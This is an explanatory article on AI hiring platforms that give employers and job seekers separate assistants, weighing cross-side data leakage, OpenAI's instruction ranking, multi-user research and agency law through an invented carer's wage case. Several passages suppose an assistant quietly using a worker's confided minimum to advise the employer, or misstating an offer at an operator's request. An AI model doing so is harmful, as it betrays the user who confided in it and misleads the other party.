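# One AI platform advising both sides of an unequal employment deal

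## What happens when one AI platform advises both sides of a job deal?

An AI hiring platform is an online service that uses AI models to match employers with workers. Some of these platforms now give each side its own assistant. The employer's assistant finds and approaches candidates, while the job seeker's suggests openings, rehearses interviews and coaches on pay. Both sides want a good match, or at least to find out quickly that there isn't one. But the same company is also advising both sides on the terms of the job, where their interests conflict. An extra hundred a month in wages for the worker costs the employer the same amount.

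Human recruiters have always been in the awkward position of advising both sides. AI recruiters differ mainly in how much people tell them. Dina (2026) reported in *Jack & Jill raises $40M to put an AI agent*, on the news site The Next Web, that users of one such assistant, Jack, had spent 12,000 hours on calls with it in recent months. On those calls, people describe what they want from their next job, and the company that stores their answers earns its money from employers.

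### Two platforms and what they promise

Jack & Jill, a London company, runs two assistants. Jack talks with candidates by phone, email and WhatsApp, while Jill takes an employer's description of a role and searches for people to fill it. Dina wrote that 350,000 people had spoken to Jack and 5,000 businesses had used Jill by September 2026. In October 2025, 49,000 candidates had spoken to Jack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jack & Jill raises $20M to fix job hunting with conversational AI* (2025). The two assistants have arranged 25,000 interviews, but the company has not said how many led to a hire.

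Candidates pay nothing. According to Jack & Jill's *FAQs*, the employer pays a success fee of 10% of the first year's base salary once the candidate signs, and gets it back if the new hire leaves or loses the job within three months. In a summary of its service updated in May 2026, Jack & Jill (2026) describes Jack as "fiduciary to the candidate" and states that the two agents "have no conflicts of interest". The law obliges a fiduciary to put another person's interests ahead of their own, so this is a large promise from a business whose fee is due only if a hire goes through.

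Jack & Jill gives every candidate their own AI assistant, Jack, and every open role its own, Jill, but the company's *Who is Jill?* tells employers that Jill "draws on all of that context" from candidates' conversations when it searches. According to the company's *AI sourcing is broken by design. Here's how we're fixing it*, Jack updates a structured profile of each person after every chat, call or message. The software removes protected characteristics, then Jill runs the profiles through a series of filters. Each filter is a separate request to an AI model and receives only the fields relevant to its decision. Candidates can also set their profile to open, selective or hidden. These measures limit how Jill uses candidates' information, but Jill chooses which fields each filter receives, and the company does not specify in that article whether a candidate's pay expectations can be one of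 them.

Much less information passes from employers to candidates. Jill works from a "brief" that can include the salary for the role, and Jack & Jill's *The Hiring Brief* states that only the employer and Jill can see it. Candidates see a "pitch", a short description of the job that the employer can edit. When an employer asks to meet someone, Jill messages that person's Jack, who presents the pitch in terms of the goals and preferences the candidate has shared. Neither side gets the other's contact details until both agree. Jack & Jill's *Introductions*, a guide for employers, says Jack uses the pitch "on your behalf". That may just be loose drafting, and it's an odd phrase for an assistant that supposedly never works for hiring companies. But it's fairly accurate, because Jack is delivering the employer's message and using what the candidate has confided to tailor it.

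Employers also see a label on each candidate. A green label means "Actively Looking", which covers people who are job hunting or between roles, according to Jack & Jill's *Search & Candidate Discovery*. Candidates pick their own label, but the company changes it if it doesn't match their behaviour. The label helps employers in a hurry decide whom to contact first, but it also gives them a clue about who may not be able to hold out for better pay.

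On a page for job seekers, Jack & Jill promises that Jack "is completely private". Taken literally, that contradicts a search that draws on what candidates tell Jack. Perhaps the company means that nobody passes on the conversations themselves, only a profile built from them. The difference matters for pay. A sample screen in Jack & Jill's *Meet Jack* shows a candidate's target of $105,000 next to a market median of $155,000, and an employer would like to see that target. On another sample screen, an employer offers $128,000 and Jack advises a counter of $148,000, because the employer won't walk away after four rounds of interviews. Jack is thus meant to coach candidates against the companies that pay for the service, so it matters what Jill can read.

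In its terms, the large job site Indeed disclaims a duty to either side, whereas Jack & Jill claims a duty to one. Indeed launched both of its assistants in autumn 2025. Career Scout, for job seekers, learns about their skills, commute, schedule and salary. Talent Scout, which Indeed says "works like a member of the employer's team", suggests improvements to job adverts, including to the pay. Yet in its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 7 July, Indeed declares that it does not and will not act as an agent for any employer or job seeker.

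Indeed is open about pooling data for matching. Its terms list job adverts, profiles, résumés, answers to screening questions, and users' searches and clicks. A profile can include job preferences, and employers can search it unless the job seeker turns that off. What happens to conversations with Career Scout is less clear. Heidi Laki, a senior product director at Indeed, described interview practice with it as "a private conversation" in HR Brew's *Indeed releases two AI agents to improve hiring process*. Indeed's *FAQs* says that Career Scout uses the profile, the user's activity and the chat to make recommendations, but not whether Talent Scout, the employer's assistant, can also use the chat. On the product page, Indeed answers a question about data by saying that security is similar to that of its other products. Security protects the data from outsiders, but that answer doesn't tell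 job seekers whether Talent Scout has access to what they tell Career Scout about pay.

### The parties

The *developer* is the company that trains the AI model, and the *operator* is the company that builds a product on it and offers that product to users. OpenAI is the developer for both of Indeed's assistants, and Indeed is the operator. Indeed uses OpenAI's models through a programming interface, as described in OpenAI's *How Indeed uses AI to help evolve the job search* (2026).

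A *principal* is the person or organization an assistant acts for, and the *counterparty* is the other party to the deal. When a job seeker asks for help with an offer, the job seeker would normally be the principal and the employer the counterparty. When the employer asks its own assistant about the same offer, the roles swap.

Many deals also have an *intermediary* between employer and worker, such as a recruiter, staffing firm or labour contractor. Jack & Jill does not let outside recruiters use Jill. Other operators are intermediaries themselves. Job Protocol's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers an AI recruiter for employers, an AI career agent for candidates and a staffing firm, all run by one British company.

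The word "agent" has two meanings here. In law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal and owes them duties, while in software it is a program that carries out tasks on instruction, often several steps at a time. The job site Indeed warns in its terms against confusing the two. The warning is fair because a program can be an agent in the software sense without anyone owing the user loyalty.

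### Three ways to build it

An operator could run a single assistant for the employer, the agency and the worker. When it answers one of them, it has access to what the others have typed. This is the crudest design, but its one advantage is that nobody is likely to mistake the assistant for their own adviser.

Or the operator could give each side its own assistant, with its own name and manner, but have both read from one store of records. Of the three designs, this one is the most likely to mislead users, because each assistant feels like a personal adviser, and people tell a personal adviser things they would never tell the other side.

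The remaining option is separate assistants with an *information barrier*, meaning rules and technical controls that keep what one client confides from reaching another client's assistant. The two sides still have to exchange offers, replies, facts about the job and the worker's qualifications to make a deal, so somebody has to decide, item by item, what may pass.

Users can't tell these designs apart from the outside. Two assistants with different names and logos may share one database. Running both on the same developer's model doesn't prove that information leaks between them, because a model answering the employer has no access to the worker's conversation unless the operator supplies it, either in the text the model reads or through further training.

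Judging by its own guides, Jack & Jill falls somewhere between sharing memory across the two sides and keeping a barrier between them. The employer's brief stays on the employer's side, while much of what the candidate says goes to the employer's side in a profile. Employers need some information about candidates to choose among them, but it's less clear why they would need to know the least a candidate would accept.

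### Why the two sides are rarely equal

An employer with forty applicants loses little if one of them walks away, but an applicant with only one offer may lose a great deal by walking away. Conditions in 2026 have made this imbalance worse for many workers. In October, LinkedIn reported that global hiring was 30% lower than before the pandemic and that each applicant was sending 30% more applications. LinkedIn sells an AI recruiting assistant to employers and presents these figures as a problem of noise for recruiters. For applicants, they mean fewer openings and more rivals for each. Indeed's chief executive, Hisayuki Idekoba, thinks something is wrong with a market in which 1,000 qualified candidates can't get hired (Fore, 2026, *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a 'vicious cycle'*).

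Employers also tend to know more than workers. An employer knows its budget, what it pays others for the same work and how many candidates remain, while the worker knows her own history and perhaps an average from a salary website. In research that Indeed cites, 88% of job seekers wanted more detail about jobs and companies up front, and almost 75% never heard back after applying, so most don't learn why they failed.

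Then there is practice. A personnel department negotiates pay every week, and most workers do it once every few years.

Dependence on the employer can matter more than all of these. A live-in worker who loses her job loses her room too. A migrant whose visa names her employer may have only a limited time to find another sponsor before she must leave the country. People in that position can't easily refuse a poor offer or complain once hired.

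The employer is sometimes the weaker party. A specialist with scarce skills and three offers can dictate terms to a small firm. A household hiring a carer may never have employed anyone, and it cannot wait for a better candidate if a parent is coming home from hospital on Friday. An experienced carer may also know the going rate, the usual hours and the standard contract far better than the family does. The labels "employer" and "worker" therefore give only a first guess about who needs help.

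### The carer, the family and the agency

In an invented case, a family wants a live-in carer for an elderly father, and an agency has found one. The family, the agency and the carer all use assistants from the same platform. The carer has told her assistant that she would accept no less than 1,800 a month, which is her *reservation wage*. The family has told its assistant that it could pay up to 2,400, which is the *employer's ceiling*. The family opens with an offer of 1,900.

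Any wage between 1,800 and 2,400 leaves both the carer and the family better off than no deal. At a wage of *w* in that range, the carer earns *w* − 1,800 more than the least she would take, and the family pays 2,400 − *w* less than the most it would pay. The two gains always add up to 600.

| Monthly wage | Carer's gain | Family's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0 | 600 |
| 1,900 (opening offer) | 100 | 500 |
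| 2,100 (midpoint) | 300 | 300 |
| 2,400 | 600 | 0 |

The range depends on each side's alternatives. If another family offered the carer an equally good post at 2,000, she would turn down anything lower, and the opening offer of 1,900 would fail. If losing this job also meant losing her visa, she might accept much less than 1,800, which would widen the range only by lowering its bottom end.

Suppose the two sides would settle on 2,100 a month if both numbers stayed secret. If the family learns that the carer would take 1,800, it can stay at 1,900 without fear of losing her. That saves the family 200 a month, or 2,400 a year, and costs the carer the same amount. If instead the carer learns that the family could pay 2,400, she can turn down 1,900 and hold out for, say, 2,350. She would then earn 250 a month more than she would at 2,100, or 3,000 more a year.

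Knowing the other side's secret limit is more useful to the side that can wait, even though either secret could in theory move the wage by up to 300 from the midpoint. A carer who needs a room by the weekend gains little from knowing the family's ceiling, because she can't credibly refuse 1,900. If both numbers come out, the split of the 600 depends mostly on how long each side can wait.

If the family's assistant has access to the carer's record and advises "hold at 1,900, there's no need to go higher", the family gets the full benefit of her secret figure of 1,800 without seeing it. *Cross-side leakage* therefore has to cover any case where one side's confidential information affects what the other side is told or advised.

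There is a good case for letting the platform, at least, know both sides' true limits, because people bluff. If the carer insisted on 2,500 and the family swore that 1,750 was its limit, a deal worth 600 a month to them jointly would collapse. A platform that knew the true figures could tell them to keep talking or, if the family's limit had really been 1,700, spare everyone the interview. Nathan Benaich, whose firm led the September investment in Jack & Jill, told Dina that the point of having an agent on each side is to make an introduction "only when both sides would take the call".

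Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, though. The job board Get on Board lets employers search for candidates whose minimum pay is below a number the employer picks, but never shows the minimum itself in those results, according to Get on Board's *Can companies see my salary expectation before I apply*. If the family ran such searches with the carer's profile in the database, she might appear for minimums under 2,000, disappear at 1,800 and reappear at 1,900. After these three searches, the family would know that her minimum is at least 1,800 and below 1,900, and that its opening offer is already enough.

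## Whom does each assistant work for?

The carer's assistant takes instructions from the carer, the platform, and the developer that trained the underlying model. When these instructions conflict, the assistant needs an order of priority. Indeed's two assistants run on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has published such an order.

### The developer's order of priority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI concedes that its released models don't fully match it yet. The edition of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by who gives them. "Root" rules, which only OpenAI can write and nobody can override, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally some guidelines that context alone can displace. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", because it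 sees the hiring platform as a software developer building on its model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Their summaries mostly concern teenagers, false premises and candour about what a model can do, and neither mentions a change to the ranking.

OpenAI gives operators a lot of freedom to direct their assistants. In its examples, a shop's assistant may steer customers away from competitors' products, and a maths tutor may withhold the solution from a pupil who demands it. By the same logic, a hiring platform could tell the carer's assistant to discuss only jobs on the platform, or never to draft a counter-offer. OpenAI relies on competition to limit such restrictions, since operators that restrict their users too much should lose them. That seems optimistic for job seekers, who go where the vacancies are and can hardly compare platforms'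 instructions without seeing them.

Operators cannot override some protections. Under the root rules, an assistant must not pass on what a user has confided without explicit authorization, even in a paraphrase from which someone could reconstruct it. It also must not help with illegal conduct, or favour people by protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. When an operator's instruction materially changes the answer, the assistant should not apply it quietly in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential.

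The rule against lying is weaker than most users would expect, because it is only a default that an operator can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator wants to hide which model its assistant runs on, and OpenAI approves a reply in which the assistant pretends not to know. OpenAI also warns that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies. So if a platform told the carer's assistant to falsely describe 1,900 as the family's limit, the remedy would mostly have to come from outside the model, unless the lie was plainly unlawful.

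OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or for other providers of language models. In March 2026, OpenAI described this rule as part of its aim to optimize replies for the user's benefit. A hiring platform is not a provider of language models, though, so the instructions it gives the assistant as operator can still reflect its interest in closing deals.

The carer is a third party in the family's conversation. OpenAI's default honesty covers third parties too, so the family's assistant should not invent a rival candidate to frighten her. It also may not take up her cause unprompted, because OpenAI bars the assistant from adopting goals that its instructions don't entail. The family, like the operator, can override the honesty default by explicitly asking for a message that calls 1,950 its absolute limit. The carer is therefore better protected from the assistant's inventions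 than from the family's. Perhaps that's tolerable, since the family could have typed the bluff itself.

### One operator with two opposed users

Suppose the platform has given the family's assistant access to the carer's record, and the family asks outright what she would settle for. OpenAI's rules are clear that her figure is private and that the assistant should decline to answer, without confirming or denying anything.

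OpenAI asks for "explicit authorization" to lift that protection, but does not say whether the carer must give it herself or whether the platform can give it for her, perhaps under terms she once clicked through.

The model also cannot independently check where a fact came from. If the platform copies "minimum 1,800" into its instructions to the family's assistant, the number looks like something the operator wants used. OpenAI tells models to treat unlabelled material as confidential, which should stop the assistant from quoting the number. It is much less clear whether the assistant may still advise the family to hold at 1,900. The ban covers disclosures that would let someone reconstruct the secret, and one piece of advice rarely does that, although it can cost the carer as much as a disclosure would.

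A single conversation shared by both sides is worse. Both have the authority of users, and a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority. If the carer writes "don't agree to less than 2,000" and the family then writes "agree on 1,900", the family's instruction prevails because it came second. OpenAI also wants models to respect the spirit of instructions, so a sensible model would stop and ask. Still, OpenAI's ranking of authority doesn't establish which of two users should count for more.

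When the carer and the platform conflict, the ranking favors the platform. If the platform tells her assistant to encourage candidates to accept first offers, the platform, as the operator, outranks her as the user. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely when asked to act against the user's best interests. That gives her some protection, but far less than she would get from the "fiduciary" that Jack & Jill promises its candidates.

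### Why a model helps whoever is typing

When someone asks a model for help with a pay offer, it will usually favor that person's side, whether they are the employer or the worker. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this tendency to the chat format and to how developers train models.

A chat model receives its text in labelled slots for standing instructions, the user's messages, and the assistant's replies. When two people share an assistant, the software typically puts both people's messages in the user slot, with each person's name in front. The model can read the names, but the format does not mark the two as separate people with separate rights. Yang and colleagues sketch an alternative that gives each user a separate slot, but none of the interfaces they tested offered this.

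Training reinforces this. Developers first teach the model to imitate good replies, one for each conversation. People then compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns from their choices to give each reply *y* in a conversation *x* a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training this second model raises the log of σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where *y*⁺ is the reply the rater preferred, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. A rater who judges a reply to the carer asks whether it helps the carer. Any disadvantage to the family affects the score only if the rater happens to think of it.

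This explanation is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not train a model with separate slots to see whether it behaved better. Across 26 models, they found that instructions from users in conflict usually led to more mistakes.

The habit of helping whoever is typing is roughly what each side of a hiring platform wants if each has its own assistant and memory. But Yang and colleagues expect that in a shared conversation, models without a rule for settling conflicts will favour assertive wording or whoever appears most often. An employer with more practice at negotiating will probably write firmer instructions than a carer.

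### The formula and its weights

An assistant that really does serve several people needs some way to trade their interests off. Yang and colleagues write the problem like this:

maximize Σ *wᵢ* *Uᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*) over all actions *a* in *A*, subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ, Π)

The sum runs over the users, from *i* = 1 to *N*.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the carer's case |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *A* | An action, and the set of all possible actions | Proposing a wage, or staying silent |
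| *N* | The number of users | 2, leaving out the agency |
| *Uᵢ* | How good the action is for user *i*, counting tasks done, privacy kept and preferences met | Each side's monthly gain |
| *Cᵢ* | User *i*'s private information | Her 1,800, their 2,400 |
| *pᵢ* | User *i*'s role and level of authority | Worker, employer |
| *wᵢ* | The priority of user *i*, zero or more | Somebody must set it |
| *C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ | Information that the policy lets the users share | The job description, the offer of 1,900 |
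| Π | The policy on whose requests take precedence and who may learn what | "Reveal neither side's limit" |
| *F* | The actions that the policy leaves open | Any proposal that discloses neither limit |

Here *m* is the monthly wage, since *w* now stands for the weights. With each side's gain measured as before, the assistant maximizes the carer's weight times (*m* − 1,800) plus the family's weight times (2,400 − *m*). Each extra unit of wage adds the carer's weight to the total and subtracts the family's. The best wage is therefore 2,400 if her weight is even slightly larger, and 1,800 if the family's is. With equal weights, the total is the same at every wage from 1,800 to 2,400, so the formula does not determine a wage.

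Those extremes come from counting every unit of money equally. One could instead assume that each further gain matters less the more someone has already gained, for instance by taking the logarithm of each side's gain. With the logarithm, the carer receives a share of the 600 equal to her share of the total weight.

| Carer's weight : family's weight | Best wage if every unit counts equally | Best wage with logarithms |
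|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 : 1 | Any wage from 1,800 to 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 2 : 1 | 2,400 | 2,200 |

Using logarithms gives less extreme results, but the wage still depends on the weights. The use of logarithms is also a choice, as is the unit of measurement. If 100 a month matters twice as much to the carer as to the family, counting in money with equal weights gives her half the weight she would have if the platform counted in wellbeing. Including the agency would add a third weight. With a flat success fee, the agency gains the same amount at any wage, so its weight would count towards making a deal but wouldn't change the wage.

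The weights must come from outside the formula, so Yang and colleagues call them "externally specified". In their tests, they fixed the weights in advance, sometimes by rank and sometimes equally. They warn that ranking people by seniority in real use could reinforce existing imbalances of power.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026), a software framework for assistants with several users, does derive weights from authority. Each user's weight is their authority score divided by the sum of everybody's scores. This is reasonable enough inside one company, because a chief executive can overrule an intern. A family and a carer who hasn't signed anything have no such hierarchy, but a platform could invent one by treating its paying customer as the senior party. If the family scored 2 and the carer 1, the carer would end up with 1,800 or 2,000, depending on the column. Before the software can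 run, a platform has to decide which weights are fair, and that is a moral question.

The formula has another problem, which a rule against disclosure does not fix. The assistant uses both private limits to work out the best action, so the action can reveal them. When the family has the larger weight and every unit counts equally, the best proposal is exactly 1,800, so the assistant proposes the carer's minimum as the wage without ever telling the family that it is her minimum. Using logarithms hides it only a little better, because a family that knew the weights were 1 to 2 could calculate her 1,800 from the proposed 2,000 and its own ceiling of 2,400.

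A platform can avoid the joint formula by giving each side an assistant that maximizes its own user's gain and gives no weight to the other side's. The wage then depends on who bargains better and who can wait longer, which may not be an improvement for this carer.

### When users misstate what they want

So far the assistant has known the true limits of both sides. In practice people tell it whatever seems to their advantage.

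Researchers in Berkeley studied this problem before today's chat assistants existed. They used a model called an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to help a person whose preferences it doesn't know at first. When the robot serves only one person, that person benefits if it learns their preferences correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines a robot that serves several people and tries to maximize their total welfare. Each person cares only about their own welfare, so each may gain by misleading the robot.

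They drew on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A procedure is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people can have any preferences, and care far more about the robot's later actions than about the demonstration itself, a straightforward procedure that doesn't use chance must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person choose, and neither is much use for reaching a compromise.

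Two simulated people each showed a simulated robot a route on a grid of 30 squares, and the robot inferred a single set of preferences from both. The second person did best by showing the route she really preferred when their tastes overlapped, but did better with a misleading route when the first person cared only about something she did not value.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (December 2020), showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration against a common family of learning methods. These methods in effect average what people demonstrate. A strategic person can therefore work out what to demonstrate by multiplying the average she wants by the number of people and subtracting what the others have shown.

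The same arithmetic works on a platform that promises to propose the midpoint between two confidential figures. If both sides are honest, the platform proposes 2,100. A carer who correctly guesses that the family's maximum is 2,400 can get 2,300 by reporting a minimum of 2 × 2,300 − 2,400, or 2,200. A family that correctly guesses that her minimum is 1,800 can get 1,900 by reporting a maximum of 2,000. If both do this, her stated minimum is 200 above the family's stated maximum, and the platform will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

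Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply directly to pay, because it assumes that people could have any preferences, while everyone knows that the carer wants more money and the family wants to spend less. But both sides are clearly still tempted to exaggerate.

Both papers offer a partial remedy, which is to have people reveal their preferences by doing something that affects them directly, so that a false signal hurts the person who sends it. In the follow-up, Fickinger and colleagues calculated the effect for a vote among three people over three options. When voting had no direct consequences for the voters, a third of the possible preferences were open to manipulation. When the direct consequences counted as much as the group's decision, the share fell to a ninth.

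A carer can type any minimum wage into a chat, so by this reasoning a platform should put little trust in the figure. It should look instead at her behaviour, such as which jobs she has turned down and at what pay. Indeed and Jack & Jill already track some of what job seekers do. But a desperate worker can't easily fake her behaviour, so tracking it gives the platform more accurate information about her, which would do her more harm if any of it reached the other side.

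### Two agents or one?

Jack & Jill's statement that its two agents have no conflicts of interest makes sense only if the agents are separate. On many platforms, the two assistants would share a model as well as an owner. The law has its own tests for who counts as an agent. In practice, it matters whether the assistants have separate instructions and memory, and whether they share an owner and model weights, the numbers inside the model that are set during training.

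Separate instructions and separate memory make a good case for counting the family's assistant and the carer's as two advisers, just as two people with the same schooling are two advisers. A model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so the assistants differ because of the text each receives. Fan and colleagues built Harness-MU around this separation. It starts a separate instance of the same model for each user and gives it only that user's material and whatever is public. One user can't slip a command into another's conversation, because the software never merges them. With that design, the family's instance need not have any more information about the carer's minimum than a stranger would.

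Yet Harness-MU also contains the best argument against this view. Before any instance writes, a component called the mediator processes everyone's instructions. It assigns each user a weight based on authority, then gives each instance a stance, such as granting a request or refusing it and offering an alternative. The instances can't see each other, but they still carry out a joint plan. If a hiring platform's mediator decided that the pay for this job should be 1,900, one instance could tell the carer to accept while the other told the family to hold firm, without either instance seeing the other side's secrets.

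A shared owner can do the same thing without a mediator. OpenAI's ranking places the operator above both users, and the operator can rewrite both sets of instructions overnight. The platform therefore decides what the carer's adviser is for, even though she may feel that the adviser is her own.

Sharing a model doesn't make the two assistants one agent, but it does matter, though less than people tend to assume. If the model's estimate of live-in carers' pay is too low, the carer's assistant will suggest asking for too little, the family's assistant will call the family's low offer fair, and neither side will get a second opinion. The family could also ask its assistant to play the carer's adviser, and because both assistants use the same model, the rehearsal might come close to the real advice. But anyone with access to that model could run the same rehearsal, and human advisers share conventional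 wisdom too. These risks are still a good reason to want different models for the two sides.

The answer therefore depends on whether the user is relying on the assistant for secrecy or for loyalty. The two assistants are separate enough for secrecy if changing only the carer's minimum in her record, from 1,800 to 2,000, would not change anything the family's assistant advises. They are separate enough for loyalty if nobody above both assistants can trade one side's interests for the other's. A platform with a sound information barrier can pass the first test, but it fails the second for as long as it alone writes both sets of instructions, even if its intentions are good.

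Publishing those instructions would at least let the carer check whether her assistant has been told to get the deal closed. OpenAI encourages operators to be open about their policies but does not require it.

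## What does the law ask of someone who acts for both sides?

Courts have long had to decide what clients can expect of solicitors, estate agents and recruiters who act for both sides of a deal. Most of the answers come from the law of agency, which covers anyone who agrees to act for a principal under the principal's control. It would clearly cover a human recruiter who represented both the carer and the family. It is less clear whether it covers an AI platform, and that depends largely on what the platform has promised.

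### The general rule

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes judge-made law, and American judges often consult it. Under its rules, an agent owes the principal a *duty of loyalty*, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the task. The agent may not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party in the same transaction, take a material benefit from a third party for work done on the principal's behalf, or use or share the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. *Dual agency*, where one agent acts for two parties with opposed interests in the same transaction, is therefore a breach unless both agree to it.

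For the carer, the ban on using secrets matters more than the ban on passing them on. A recruiter who never mentions her 1,800 but tells the family to hold at 1,900 because of it has used her information for somebody else's purposes. Agency law forbids this, but OpenAI's rules for its models don't make clear whether a model may do the same.

English judges take a similar starting point. In the leading case, reported by Estates Gazette as *Bristol & West Building Society v Mothew (t/a Stapely & Co)*, a solicitor acted for both a couple buying a house for £73,000 and the building society lending them £59,000. He admitted that he had negligently failed to tell the society certain facts. The Court of Appeal held in 1996 that this was careless but not disloyal. Lord Justice Millett wrote in *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society* that someone who "loyally does his incompetent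 best" for his master is not unfaithful.

By that test, a platform that advises the carer to ask for too little has been careless at worst if the cause is poor pay data, but disloyal if it gave the low figure to get the deal closed, assuming it owed her loyalty at all. She could not tell which from the figure alone, because it would be the same in both cases.

Millett also set out the legal duties of someone with two principals. If the principals' interests may conflict, anyone who acts for both without the informed consent of each is disloyal from the start, even if he harms neither. With their consent, he must still serve each as faithfully as if he had no other client. If he can't do his duty to one without failing the other, he may have to stop acting for at least one of them, and preferably both.

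### What consent can cure

Consent can make an arrangement acceptable that would otherwise be a breach, but it must meet certain conditions. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent must seek consent in good faith, deal fairly with the principal, and disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act or transaction, or a type of transaction that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

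A carer who ticks a box allowing a platform to use her data for better matching has hardly consented to its using the lowest pay she would accept to advise the family. To get that consent, the platform would have to tell her, roughly, that the family may pay her less because of what she typed. Few people would agree to that, and the rule is presumably intended to have this result.

Even when both sides have consented, the agent owes each of them good faith, fair dealing and disclosure. The agent must disclose all facts that would reasonably affect a principal's judgment, and the carer's minimum would certainly affect the family's. Read literally, this duty requires someone who acts for both to tell each side the other's limit, but another rule forbids revealing either. The agent may, however, withhold anything a principal has indicated a wish not to know, so both sides can agree at the outset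 that neither will learn the other's limit. A platform that wants to represent both would be wise to get that agreement in plain words. Without it, each side has some ground for complaint whether the platform reveals the limits or withholds them.

Courts sometimes read such an agreement into a contract that doesn't mention it. In *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), a Privy Council appeal from Bermuda, Kelly had hired a firm of estate agents to sell his house. The firm was also selling the house next door. In April 1985 Ross Perot agreed to buy the neighbour's house for $2 million and, on the same day, offered $2.5 million for Kelly's. Kelly accepted. The agents never told him about the other purchase, which would have suggested that Perot wanted both houses and might pay extra to get them.

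The trial judge awarded Kelly $200,000, or 8% of the sale price, as his estimate of what the silence had cost. That figure was largely guesswork. Kelly gave no evidence about what he would have done had he been told, and the only valuer to testify put the house at $2.1 million to $2.3 million, below what he had received. Kelly lost on appeal. The Privy Council held that everyone who hires an estate agent knows that the agent also acts for rival sellers and learns their confidential information. The contract therefore contained an implied term that the agents could act for those sellers and keep that information confidential. isurv's *Kelly v Cooper*, a summary for surveyors, explains that estate agents couldn't do their job otherwise.

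Hiring platforms will want to rely on this case, because every carer on a platform knows that it serves other carers and can't expect to learn what they have told it. But Kelly and his neighbour were competing sellers, whereas a carer and her employer are on opposite sides of the same deal. The decision also only allowed the agents to keep information from Kelly. It didn't allow them to use his own confidential information against him.

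Twelve years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to excuse a law firm in the same way. The firm, Barker Booth & Eastwood, had acted for both the developer Ian Hilton and the man buying his development, in a £350,000 deal to build and sell six flats. According to Estates Gazette, the buyer was a former bankrupt just out of prison for fraudulent trading. The firm did not tell Hilton this. It had even advanced the buyer's deposit, which, according to the Law Gazette, made him look wealthy. The deal collapsed and left Hilton fighting bankruptcy.

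The Court of Appeal had accepted that Hilton's contract with the firm contained an implied exception for whatever the firm had to keep confidential, an argument close to the one that won in *Kelly*. The Lords disagreed. The firm had promised full service to both clients, and if its promises were incompatible, that was its own fault and it had to compensate Hilton. As the law firm CMS's *Potential pitfalls in acting for both sides* points out, the solicitors' practice rules of the time also barred a firm from acting for both sides once a conflict arose, even with the clients' informed consent.

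Suppose the family tells its assistant that it never paid the last carer for her final month. The platform then holds information that the new carer badly needs. If it has promised the family secrecy and the carer loyalty, it must break one of those promises, and after *Hilton* it can't use its promise to the family as an excuse for breaking its promise to the carer. The platform could avoid this conflict by promising less, for instance by telling the carer from the beginning that her assistant will never pass on what families confide. That is honest, but it means she doesn't have a fully loyal adviser.

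A sound information barrier helps with this only if the law treats the two halves of the firm as separate. Otherwise the platform counts as having both facts, even when neither assistant has access to the other's records.

### How different trades draw the line

American estate agents work under state law, which varies. Many states allow dual agency if both parties consent in writing. Some also let a brokerage assign one of its agents to the seller and another to the buyer. Each "designated" agent serves one client, while the broker who supervises them stays neutral. This arrangement is the closest human equivalent of Jack and Jill, and it has the same weakness, because both agents work for a firm that earns more when it handles both sides of the deal.

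Florida bans dual agency but lets a "transaction broker" help both parties, who give up the right to the broker's undivided loyalty. The broker must deal honestly with both. Unless a party waives the protection in writing, the broker must not reveal that the seller would accept less than the asking price, that the buyer would pay more than the written offer, or why either of them wants the deal. Hiring platforms could usefully copy the rule about motives, because if the family learns that the carer has to leave her present room by Saturday, it hardly needs to know the least she would accept.

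For lawyers the rules are stricter. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt in their own versions, deal with conflicts between current clients in Rule 1.7. A lawyer may continue only on four conditions:

- the lawyer reasonably believes that each client will get competent and diligent service;
- no other law forbids the arrangement;
- neither client is bringing a claim against the other in the same proceeding;
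- each client gives informed consent, which the lawyer confirms in writing.

So the client's signature isn't enough, because the lawyer must also have reasonable grounds for believing that the arrangement can work. Under the official commentary, a lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally antagonistic. Two friends founding a company can share a lawyer, but a family and a carer who haven't yet agreed on her wage are directly opposed on pay, and a cautious lawyer would send one of them elsewhere.

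Rule 4.3 covers a professional who serves one side and talks directly to someone with no adviser, a situation that will be more common on hiring platforms. The lawyer must not state or imply that he is disinterested, and must correct the other person's misunderstanding of his role if he should have noticed it. If their interests may conflict, the only legal advice he may give that person is to get a lawyer. An employer's assistant that messages candidates could follow the same rule without much trouble. It would tell the carer that it works for the employer, and it would not tell her that 1,900 is a good offer for someone in her position.

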